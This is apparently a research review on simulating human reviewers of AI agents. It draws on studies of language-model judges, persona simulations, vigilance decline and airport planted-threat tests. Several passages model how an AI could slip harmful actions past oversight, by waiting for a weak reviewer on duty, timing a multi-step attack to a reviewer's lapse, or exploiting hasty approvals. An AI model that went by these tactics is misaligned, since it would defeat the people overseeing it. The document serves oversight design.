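Robotics researchers had already used flawed simulated people. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher watches two short clips of a robot and says which is better, and the robot learns from many such choices. Human teachers are too slow for quick comparisons between learning methods, so most researchers had simulated perfect ones. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) added teachers with one flaw each. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one skips pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, and one calls close pairs a tie. A short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, so an event ten steps before the end counts about 35% as much as one at the last step.

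Another teacher makes mistakes in a more lifelike way, erring more often when the clips are close in score. It prefers the better clip 73% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 95% of the time when the gap is 3 points.

The two learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with simulated teachers who skipped pairs or called ties, and often did poorly with teachers who gave wrong answers. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, skips and ties led to better results than perfect answers. This is a reason to let reviewers say "I can't tell" when their judgements serve as training data. That option helps less at a live permission prompt, where someone still has to decide whether the command runs.

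*RIME* (2024) used the same scripted teachers. These teachers are convenient for comparing methods, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people's behavior may not match any single flaw.

### Language models as judges

A programmed overseer works only on tasks where a program can compute the right answer. A language model can read an argument or a shell command and give a verdict, so it can stand in for a reviewer on a much wider range of tasks.

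Research on debate made simulated overseers common. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI systems argue about a story that the judge could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of language-model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Both groups gained 28 points, so the language models were a very good proxy for how much debate helps people, but they were 12 points less accurate than people both with and without debate.

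*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) then used weaker language models in place of human judges on a broader set of tasks. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but results were mixed otherwise. It is hard to say whether human judges would show the same pattern.

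If judges rate each claim in a debate as true or false, signal detection theory also allows a finer comparison between a simulated judge and a human one than accuracy alone. Suppose half the claims are false, and one judge rejects 70% of the false claims and 30% of the true ones, while another rejects 45% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. Both are right 70% of the time, but the second is better at telling true claims from false ones, with a sensitivity of about 1.5 compared with 1.0 for the first. The second judge is also too trusting, and could reach about 78% accuracy by rejecting claims more readily. The first judge has no bias in either direction, so the same change would not help. If a language model behaved like the first judge and people behaved like the second, accuracy alone would not reveal the difference. It would also be useful to record how confident judges are in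 each rating, because a person who is wrong but unsure may ask for help.

Turan used language models as stand-ins for reviewers of coding agents. Three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, each labelled the 125 actions from the capacity model. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The cautious and strict personas agreed with each other fairly well (0.71 on a similar measure for pairs). The pragmatic persona agreed less with either of them (0.42 and 0.47). It labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious persona labelled 45 safe.

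Turan acknowledges that the personas are only a proxy for people and treats the 0.52 as an estimate of how contestable these judgements are. I would be cautious about even that reading.

The prompts gave the three personas different tolerances for risk, so the figure partly reflects how differently the prompts were worded, and real reviewers could agree more or less. Personas seem to be an easy way to vary the criterion, but none of the three represents a reviewer who is tired or has lost skill.

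### Where simulated answers match human averages

Several studies have found that language models reproduce average human answers well. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) describes work in which Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as good as human forecasters' predictions, but they tended to be too large. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, reports correlations of 0.85 to 0.94 for the same work.

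The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues released in 2025. They further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They say it can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They started from an earlier finding that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. They reworded 30 of these scenarios, changing only a few words but greatly altering the meaning. In one, a man who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" now does it "to shave him". They then compared ratings by 374 people with those of four models, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

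The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original wording, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording. People changed their ratings by 2.2 points on average, Centaur by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini by 0.42. For the beard, the human average rose from −2.9 to +0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.9 to −3.8.

This weakness matters for reviewing commands, because a command that deletes files in a cache folder can differ by only a few characters from one that deletes files one folder higher. But the test is limited. Some of the new scenarios are bizarre, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", and some of the human ratings near zero may mean that people were puzzled. Centaur and plain Llama also came closer to people than the two GPT models did. All four models are old, and current ones probably read such sentences more carefully. That would make them better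 reviewers but not necessarily better simulations of people, who can easily miss a changed letter when they skim a prompt.

Schröder and colleagues also summarise other criticisms of Centaur, including Bowers and colleagues' point that it has none of the limits of human cognition built in, so it can behave in ways no person could. This matters here because such limits are the main reason a simulated overseer is useful.

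### Simulated people are too much alike

If an oversight scheme depends on differences between reviewers, a simulation needs to reproduce those differences as well as the average. Suppose half the reviewers on a team each catch 95% of harmful actions and the other half each catch 45%. The average is 70%, so if the harmful actions are random errors, 30% of them get past the team. An AI system that can tell who is on duty and waits for a weak reviewer gets 55% through. A simulation in which every reviewer catches 70% would not show this risk.

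*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) tested whether language models vary as much as people do on a simple task. It used recordings of 106 people naming as many words beginning with F as they could in one minute. Each of 34 language models then played all 106 people, given each person's age, education and number of correct words. The people produced 476 different words in total. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 across its 106 simulated people. Newer models often produced fewer, with 110 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 73 for Gemini 3 Pro. Using a randomly chosen model for each simulated person also produced less variety than the real people showed, probably because the models share so much vocabulary.

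Naming words is very different from reviewing commands. If simulated reviewers show the same lack of variety, it would distort safety estimates in two directions. The simulation would have too few very poor reviewers, which would make a scheme look safer than it is. It would also overstate how strongly two reviewers' mistakes are related, because near-copies of the same model miss the same things, and so undervalue a second human check.

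A natural remedy is to give the model more information about each person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) uses four public sets of survey and experiment data to test whether this works. It splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If the average answer is 60 and Ana answers 80, her deviation is 20. A model that predicts about 60 for everyone will have a small average error without capturing how Ana differs from the average.

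Most of the accuracy of simulated people came from predicting the average answer. In all four datasets, predicting that average for everyone beat the language model by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The model's predictions explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in how people differed from the average. Random noise cannot account for most of the rest. In one dataset, the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation was stable.

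Richer descriptions helped a little. In the largest comparison of personas, the share of variation explained rose from 0.1% with no description to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Further training on human answers raised the spread of a model's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. It also made the model worse at predicting how a particular person would answer a particular question, which a tester who checked only the spread would miss.

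These results also change how to read some favourable ones. Toubia and colleagues built simulated people that matched real people's answers almost as accurately as those people matched their own answers when asked again. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, the language model reached 89% of that human benchmark, while using the average answer as the prediction reached 93%.

In oversight, the stable differences that the models mostly miss would be things like one reviewer regularly overlooking database commands and another overlooking network settings. A manager who wants to pair reviewers with different blind spots needs to know these differences, and a persona that says "database engineer, 12 years' experience" probably won't reveal them. Language models might still predict which commands people in general find hard to judge. That would be enough to decide which commands need a second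 look, though someone would have to check the predictions against real reviewers first.

### How much depends on the analyst's choices

Anyone who simulates people with a language model has to choose a model and its settings, and decide how to describe each person and present the questions. Cummins tried 252 combinations of such choices on data from 85 people who completed two questionnaires, one on belief in a just world and one on gut feelings about racial groups. The two scores correlated at 0.26 in the real data, while the correlation in the simulations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

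Small changes had large effects. The closest combination gave 0.24, but raising its temperature, which controls randomness, from 1 to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave zero. Combinations that did well on one measure often did badly on another. Cummins then applied 66 combinations to a well-known study by Argyle and colleagues, and the match between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

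The simulations' errors look less serious given that the human sample had only 85 people. When Cummins split the real participants in half and used one half to predict the correlation in the other, the typical error was 0.24, about the same as the simulations' 0.26. The simulations' average correlation across all combinations, 0.21, was also close to the real one. The greater danger is in picking a single combination, especially after seeing the results. A company that tried 252 simulated overseers could probably find one with a reassuring catch rate. Fixing the set-up in advance, or publishing the whole range of results, would make this harder.

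Schröder and colleagues mention a more basic objection by Harding and colleagues. Researchers need human data to check whether a simulation is accurate, and once they have that data they could use it directly. This objection is persuasive for a single psychology study but less so for oversight, where a tester may want to try hundreds of thresholds and queue orders. A few hundred real reviews could be enough to check a simulated overseer, which could then be used to test all of these settings, as long as they stay close to the ones used in the check.

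### Simulated people who do not tire

Low effort may be the hardest thing to simulate. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) gave GPT-4o and real people nearly the same repetitive job of editing one AI-written summary after another, each for a particular audience, such as children watching television. The researchers wanted to know whether software could reduce the editing by learning an editor's preferences.

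The software produced better summaries after a single example when the editors were simulated, but the researchers found no convincing benefit with 30 people and concluded that it wasn't worth its cost. GPT-4o's edits were thorough and consistent, which made its preferences easy to learn, whereas people often just deleted a few sentences. Their edited summaries for children averaged 88 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 157 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also tended to rewrite summaries that were already suitable, until the researchers first asked it whether any change was needed.

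The real difference in effort was probably larger. Of the 64 people who finished, Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. They report that looser exclusion rules would not have changed their conclusions much. Excluding these 34 people makes sense in a study of writing style, but they would be the most relevant reviewers in a study of oversight because they approved work without properly checking it.

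A few studies have looked at simulated people over time. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told five language models to play students with different levels of attention difficulties. Each simulated student talked about the school day for nine turns and filled in a questionnaire about its symptoms every three turns. Three of the five models also rated the symptoms that showed in the conversation, without seeing the student's instructions.

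Students with severe difficulties described themselves in almost the same way throughout. But in free conversation, their visible symptoms fell by 4 points on a 36-point scale. With a fixed script that kept returning to relevant situations, such as lectures and homework, they fell by only 0.1 points. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the later parts of the free conversations may simply have given the students fewer occasions to show their symptoms.

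If an inattentive simulated reviewer drifted in the same way, it would seem to become more attentive during a shift, the opposite of fatigue. A queue of prompts is closer to the scripted conversation, so the drift might be small. But the reviewer would then be equally inattentive all day, and a tester would have no decline to study. Asking the model whether it is still playing a tired person would not reveal either problem. The study also rated what simulated students said about their attention, and gave them no task where they could make mistakes. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues cite other work in which models told to act as weaker students still performed well, which suggests that lost skill is also hard to simulate by instruction.

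Over-trust is also hard to simulate because it develops with experience. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reviews evidence that language models fail to form realistic habits or to learn over repeated interactions as people do. A simulated reviewer may therefore see 500 harmless prompts without becoming any more trusting. The paper also warns that models may recognise a test and change their answers. In an oversight test, this could make a simulated reviewer unusually suspicious.

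Language models change during long runs, but testers should not mistake this for human fatigue. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) followed AI agents that worked on machine-learning tasks for up to six hours. Their average response was 30% to 45% shorter in hours three to five than in the first two hours. Later stages of a task may need shorter responses, and response length is a poor indicator of how many errors a reviewer would miss.

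For now, testers have to program a simulated reviewer's fatigue, as Zhang and colleagues did with FALCON's fatigue curve. That curve treats every item as equally tiring, a weakness that language models could help address. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how demanding people would find a task, using a standard NASA questionnaire that covers such things as mental demand and frustration. They compared the predictions with the ratings of 162 people who drafted emails, shopped on a website or talked with an AI agent. The predictions were closest when the AI agent had a human persona and carried out the task itself, although it responded to different sources of workload than people did. With better predictions, a fatigue formula could count a long deployment script as more tiring than a one-line command. It would still need data from real people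 on how quickly their catch rate falls as the work adds up.

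## Laboratory experiments on sustained attention

Since the Second World War, psychologists have measured how quickly people start to miss things, mostly by asking volunteers to watch a dull display for a rare event. This task is much simpler than reviewing an AI agent's work, but it lets researchers time the decline in attention closely and test remedies.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A pointer like a clock hand moved round a blank white surface one step per second. About once every two minutes it jumped two steps, and the participant had to report the jump.

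In an experiment Mackworth published in 1948, some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council review, detection accuracy fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Accuracy recovered fully after the half-hour break.

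Two other groups had something else to do during a two-hour watch. One group had to wait for instructions by telephone, which made their performance worse overall. After an hour, they received a single message to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. The other group also watched a display of an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone. Mackworth told them to be on high alert and expect more signals when it did, but this had no effect.

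In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) conclude from Mackworth's work that an interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. The telephone message complicates this conclusion because it both interrupted participants and urged them to try harder. The danger-zone briefing, a warning given in advance, clearly failed. A notice at the start of a shift telling reviewers to be careful is more like that briefing than the telephone call.

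In later experiments, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15. It happens faster when the task is difficult. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which people watch a stream of pictures that mostly last 800 milliseconds and report the few that last 1,120. Within three minutes, people detect fewer of the longer pictures.

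People in vigilance experiments get worse almost at once and then level off, which doesn't fit the formulas for a tiring reviewer in Zhang et al. and Turan. FALCON's example expert is still at 92% after a fifth of the session, and Turan's reviewer is perfect until they reach capacity. Suppose a reviewer's catch rate falls steadily from 80% to 60% over the first half-hour and stays there. A ten-minute test would give about 77%, but the average over two hours is 62.5%.

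### Three ways to fall from 80% to 60%

A reviewer might at first catch 80% of the harmful actions they see and wrongly stop 5% of the harmless ones, but later catch only 60% of the harmful ones. If an oversight scheme shows this reviewer 90% of all harmful actions, the share that gets through rises from 28% to 46%. At least three changes in the reviewer could explain this decline.

The reviewer may have become more reluctant to object, which is a shift in criterion. In that case, sensitivity, the ability to tell harmful from harmless, stays at z(0.80) − z(0.05), or about 2.49. With a catch rate of 60%, z(false alarm rate) must then be 0.25 − 2.49 = −2.24, or a false alarm rate of about 1.3%.

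Alternatively, harmful actions may stand out less to the reviewer. If the reviewer still stops 5% of harmless actions, sensitivity has dropped to about 1.9 (0.25 + 1.64).

The reviewer may also judge as well as ever but stop looking a quarter of the time, in gaps that psychologists call lapses. If the reviewer raises no objections during a lapse, both rates drop by a quarter, the catch rate to 60% and the false alarm rate to 3.75%. Putting these rates into the formula gives a sensitivity of 2.0, which would wrongly suggest that the reviewer's judgement had got worse.

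| What changed | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Calculated sensitivity | Result of making the reviewer more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | – |
| Criterion | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 | Catches 80% again, with 5% false alarms |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | Catches 80% again, with about 15% false alarms |
| Lapses | 60% | 3.75% | 2.0 | Cannot catch more than 75% |

All three cases give the same safety estimate but need different remedies. Skinner and Giesbrecht argue that much vigilance research cannot distinguish such cases because it relies on detection rates alone.

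People who watch for rare events raise so few false alarms that the rate has almost no room to fall, so a change in criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity even when researchers count false alarms. Suppose a volunteer catches 80% of signals and has a false alarm rate of 0.5%, or one expected false alarm in 200 harmless items. If only the criterion shifts, until the volunteer catches 60%, the expected number drops to about 0.2. In a single session, the researcher will probably see one false alarm or none in either case.

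### The dispute over what declines

Two pairs of researchers reached opposite conclusions in 1963. One pair, Broadbent and Gregory, asked people how confident they were in each judgement, which provides more information than a yes or no. They found that people became more reluctant to report a signal but no worse at recognising one. Klein and Feltmate point out that, oddly, detections did not fall in that study. Broadbent and Gregory again found no loss of sensitivity in a 1965 study, which used flashes of light every 3.5 seconds, a few of them slightly brighter.

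J. F. Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused. They found a clear fall in sensitivity, even when participants had to choose which of several periods contained the pause. This is strong evidence, because participants who must choose a period cannot hold back from reporting a pause.

The speed of the task might reconcile the two results. In 1979, Parasuraman played sounds to people at either 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a tone every time and had to remember its usual loudness to notice when it was slightly louder. Catch rates and false alarm rates fell in all four conditions, which suggests a shift in criterion. Sensitivity fell only when the sounds came fast and people had to compare them with a memory.

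A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues weakened Parasuraman's rule. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of those conditions. The average loss was 0.71, measured in units of the random variation in the scores. Under the rule, slow, purely sensory tasks that need no memory should show no loss, but the seven conditions with such tasks had an average loss of 0.91.

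Swets reviewed the experiments of the 1970s and estimated that sensitivity fell by around 20% in the studies that found a loss. For the reviewer in the example, a 20% loss would lower the catch rate from 80% to about 63% if the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, so even an effect that appears only in some tasks could be important.

People made few false alarms, which casts doubt on many of these results. In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, they added a few words for animals without four legs, which drew enough false alarms to measure. When they compared only the targets with these added words, people had become more reluctant to respond but no worse at telling the two kinds of word apart. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*,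 replied that the experiment was unsuitable for separating reluctance from a loss of ability to tell the words apart. They also said that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

A newer method separates all three explanations by varying the strength of the signals and plotting how often people report them at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A more reluctant observer needs stronger signals, which shifts the curve to the right. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top, because someone who isn't looking misses even the strongest signals. The same method could work for reviewers of AI actions. If they miss a command that plainly deletes a production database about as often as one whose harm is harder to spot, they are probably not reading the commands.

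McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied this method to 99 young adults and found evidence for all three mechanisms. In a larger experiment, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, had 356 people judge whether two dots were too far apart. The dots appeared against visual noise at 40 trials a minute, conditions chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. Participants adopted a stricter criterion for saying the dots were too far apart and had more lapses, but the study found "decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity". The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a misspecified model. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, report a similar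 result for a different task.

The recent evidence therefore favours criterion shifts and lapses. Klein and Feltmate still think it unwarranted to rule out sensitivity losses in every situation, and they want the older comparisons of task types repeated with methods that avoid the false alarm problem. Until then, a simulated overseer should probably have a rising criterion and increasingly frequent lapses. A loss of sensitivity could be a separate setting for fast work that relies on memory.

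### Feedback, rest and easier comparisons

If a reviewer has only become more reluctant, feedback or rewards may be enough to reverse the change. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) tested feedback on 595 students. A character appeared about once a second for nine minutes. The students had to press a key if it was a 0 and do nothing if it was a D or a backward D. After each block of 90 characters, everyone had a ten-second pause, during which about half saw their accuracy for that block and the rest saw only a countdown.

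According to the fitted trends, catch rates fell by about 13 percentage points from the first block to the fifth without feedback, and by about 2 with it. With feedback, the criterion shifted less than half as much, and sensitivity fell by about 0.1 instead of 0.7.

If people lose sensitivity because they run out of some mental resource, the sensitivity result is surprising, since a percentage on a screen gives them no extra rest. Robison and colleagues take it as evidence that people have the capacity throughout but gradually give more of it to other thoughts. The students without feedback also raised slightly more false alarms over time, which a shift in criterion cannot explain. They may really have lost sensitivity, or some of them may have started pressing the key carelessly.

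Feedback is harder to give in real oversight, because nobody knows the right answer for most of the actions a reviewer approves. An organisation could score reviewers on items it had planted. Robison and colleagues also cite studies in which false feedback helped, as long as people believed it was real. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from feeling that the work matters. However, reviewers who discovered the deception would have good reason to ignore later scores. Feedback also seems to need repeating. People who trained with it often did better in later tests without it, but in two such studies their performance still declined during the test.

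A reviewer whose sensitivity really has fallen may need rest or easier material. Even a brief rest can help. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched for signals on a clocklike device while responding to flashes of light. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in both tasks.

Making the material easier to review mostly means relying less on the reviewer's memory. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recommends displays that show the standard for comparison next to the item being judged. For example, a programmer approving a delete command could see a list of the files it would remove instead of having to remember what is in the folder. This could help whichever explanation is right, as long as the programmer is looking.

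### Lapses and runs of misses

Lapses differ from the other two explanations in that someone who is daydreaming or has looked away will usually miss several items in a row. Klein and Feltmate describe the result as a period with fewer responses, both correct and incorrect.

Suppose an AI agent's attack takes three steps, and a reviewer who catches any one of them will stop it. The reviewer catches nothing during lapses, which take up a quarter of the time, and 80% of steps otherwise, for an average catch rate of 60%. If misses were independent, all three steps would get through with a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%. But if the steps are so close together that a lapse covers either all three or none, the probability is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2³, or about 26%. A simulated overseer that draws a new random number for each step would therefore underestimate the attack's chance of success by a factor of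 four.

After missing one step, this reviewer has a 70% chance of missing the next. The dependence formula in THERP, a method used by nuclear engineers, gives the same 70% when d is 0.5, the value THERP assigns to "high" dependence.

Little of this research measures how long lapses last. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley) uses a model in which a person's state on each trial is random and independent of their state on the trial before. This is good enough to estimate how common lapses are, but it leaves out how long they last, which matters most for a multi-step attack. Response times may help with this. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), an editorial that introduces a collection of recent studies, mentions work by Shelat and colleagues in which patterns in response times predicted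 lapses shortly before they happened.

The harm a lapse causes also depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. In the clock test, doing nothing meant missing the signal, as it does for someone watching an agent's log while the agent keeps working. At a permission prompt, the agent waits, so a reviewer who has looked away only causes a delay. The dangerous lapse there is clicking "yes" without reading the command. A simulated overseer that answers permission prompts therefore needs a setting for how often an inattentive person approves.

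Adding a second person has not always improved detection in experiments, even though two people are unlikely to daydream at exactly the same moments. *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists several experiments in which teams detected more than people working alone, one in which they did no better and one in which they did worse. In another experiment, the presence of a second person improved performance only if that person could see how well the first was doing. A second reviewer may therefore help as much by making the first accountable as by checking the same material, and a simulation that just multiplies two miss rates could overestimate or underestimate the effect.

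### From clock-watching to agent logs

An agent's log or code could be easier to stay attentive to than a clock hand, because the material has meaning, it varies from one item to the next, and the reviewer often sets the pace. The closest experimental evidence concerns meaning and complexity, and it is inconsistent.

Gyles and colleagues told participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers showing activity on four servers, and had to judge whether the numbers as a group were high enough to suggest an attack. A fifth of the trials were attacks. Over 12 minutes, the share of attacks they caught fell by about one percentage point, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of trials, but people also became better at estimating the average of the numbers, and the two changes partly cancelled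 out.

This result is reassuring, with two reservations. The task lasted only twelve minutes, although the same team had found a clear decline in that time with a visual task. Gyles and colleagues also excluded 20 of their 200 participants for scoring close to chance in at least one of the three four-minute blocks. They meant to remove people who had misunderstood the task, but the rule would also remove anyone who started well and then gave up.

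Other studies of meaningful material have had conflicting results. In a 1984 study, people looked for pairs of digits that differed by no more than one, and their detections fell over time. When the rule also required the digits to sum to between 4 and 14, detections gradually rose. Another team could not reproduce the rise. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. When Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their detections got worse from the first signal.

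Adams's result is a warning for anyone who tests reviewers. A catch rate may stay level all day but be low throughout, and a study that looks only for a decline would give a favorable result.

Practice can also hide a decline. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people respond to targets on a screen while doing a simulated driving task for about 12 minutes. Whether and when performance got worse depended on the measure and on how fast the targets came. They note that people who are still learning a task may improve at first, which can mask or delay the effects of fatigue. The catch rate of new coding agent users could likewise rise during their first sessions because of practice rather than alertness.

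The largest gap is self-paced work, because all of these experiments set the pace for the participant. Indirect evidence suggests that control over the pace would help. People do worse when items arrive at irregular intervals, probably because they can't use predictable gaps to rest. A reviewer who can pause at will can rest whenever they want, but a bored reviewer can also speed up. In a forced-pace experiment, boredom shows up as missed signals or slower responses, whereas at a permission prompt it may show up as approvals that take half a second. A model of self-paced review should therefore let the time spent on each item shrink as the session goes on.

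Lupiáñez and colleagues summarise studies in which greater motivation or interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance. Programmers usually care about what their agent is building, but this may not make them better reviewers than clock-watchers, because a permission prompt interrupts the work they care about and delays the result. According to the opportunity-cost account of the vigilance decrement, people withdraw attention from a task when something else seems more worthwhile, and a programmer facing a prompt always has something else to do.

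Staff who review alerts from automated monitors are closer to Mackworth's radar operators, since watching is their main job. They may also have long quiet periods and then get many alerts at once when something goes wrong. In a 1975 experiment by Krulewitz and colleagues, people who switched from a slow stream of events to a fast one detected considerably fewer signals than people who had worked at the fast rate from the start. Testers who measure the catch rate with a steady queue could therefore overestimate it for the first minutes of a real incident.

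## Planted-error tests in airports, clinics and code review

A tester can estimate what share of problems an employer's staff miss by putting *planted items*, which are known errors or harmless imitations of a threat, into real or realistic work. The tester knows where the items are, so the share that reviewers find gives a catch rate. Laboratory experiments on how quickly volunteers tire of watching a clock hand can't supply this figure for a particular workplace, and neither can ordinary work records, which don't list the problems that everyone overlooked.

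Airports test their screeners with planted items every day, and researchers have tested reviewers by planting errors in scientific manuscripts and program code. Breast screening is a useful comparison that needs no planted items, because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags and send suspicious bags for a manual search. They almost never see a real bomb or gun, so many airports use threat image projection (TIP), which inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a threat into the images of randomly chosen bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button or marks the spot. The system then shows whether the threat had been inserted. It also alerts screeners when they miss an inserted threat.

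*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed two years of TIP records from a European airport, covering 642,035 planted images and 1,482 screeners. The same screeners missed 13% of the planted threats at the checkpoint and about 12% in a quiet room away from the passengers. Their catch rate fell slightly during sessions of about 20 minutes, and fell a little faster when they had more bags to check per minute.

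Detection varied much more between screeners than with time on task. In the fitted model, an average screener at the checkpoint catches about 87% of planted threats, and one standard deviation more time on the task lowers this by only about 0.3 percentage points. But a screener one standard deviation below average catches about 80%, while one a standard deviation above average catches about 92%. The weaker screener misses two and a half times as many threats as the stronger one.

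European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this limit is necessary by letting 22 screeners work for up to an hour while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Over four months, both groups caught about 86% of planted threats. In the longer sessions, the catch rate fell over time only when the workload was high. Buser and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier work by Meuter and Lacherez, where the catch rate of screeners who checked more than 5.4 images a minute fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

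These results probably understate the effect of requiring screeners to work a full hour, because those in the longer sessions could stop when they felt tired and averaged only 35 minutes. Most survey respondents thought about half an hour was best.

As sessions went on, the screeners also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Similarly, when certified screeners inspected 1,000 images over four hours in *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007), detections and false alarms both fell while sensitivity stayed the same. Recent vigilance experiments agree: people mainly became more reluctant to object. In another simulation, reported in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, professional screeners performed as well at the end of an hour as at the start. Breaks made them less distressed but no more accurate.

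The screeners in the four-month trial had a catch rate of 86%, but they also rejected between 11% and 12% of all bags. Claude Code users reject a smaller share of permission prompts. Some of the rejected bags contained a prohibited item, such as a bottle of water, so the false alarm rate must be lower than the rejection rate, which puts the screeners' sensitivity at about 2.3 or higher. A tester who uses the 86% catch rate to simulate a programmer should also consider whether the programmer would tolerate that many interruptions.

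### When screeners can recognise a planted threat

Planted items give a misleading catch rate if they look different from real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The researchers adjusted for how they had sampled the images and found that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the system put the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

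The airport's screeners caught 88% of planted threats overall. If they caught all of the unrealistic 34%, they caught only about 82% of the rest (0.54 ÷ 0.66), so their miss rate for realistic threats would be 18% instead of 12%. This is a rough upper limit on the distortion, since screeners surely miss some of the unrealistic images too. The distortion would be worse if screeners learned to search for signs of TIP instead of weapons, which Riz à Porta and colleagues mention as a possible security problem.

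Covert tests avoid this problem because the tester carries a physical object through a real checkpoint. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) has run such tests repeatedly. DHS OIG (2017) found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures at checkpoints, and DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reported the same kinds of weakness for checked baggage. The detailed results are secret, but *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) mentions an undercover operation in which screeners missed most of the mock weapons and explosives.

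TIP and covert tests measure different things, so comparing their results doesn't show that TIP greatly exaggerates how good screeners are. Covert testers look for weak points, while TIP places threats at random. An airport can also fail a covert test because of the machine or the procedure, even if the screener does nothing wrong. For AI oversight, a TIP-like test is closer to measuring how many accidental errors a reviewer catches, and a covert test is closer to measuring what happens when the AI system is trying to get something past the reviewer. A good result on the first is only weak evidence that the reviewer would do well on the second.

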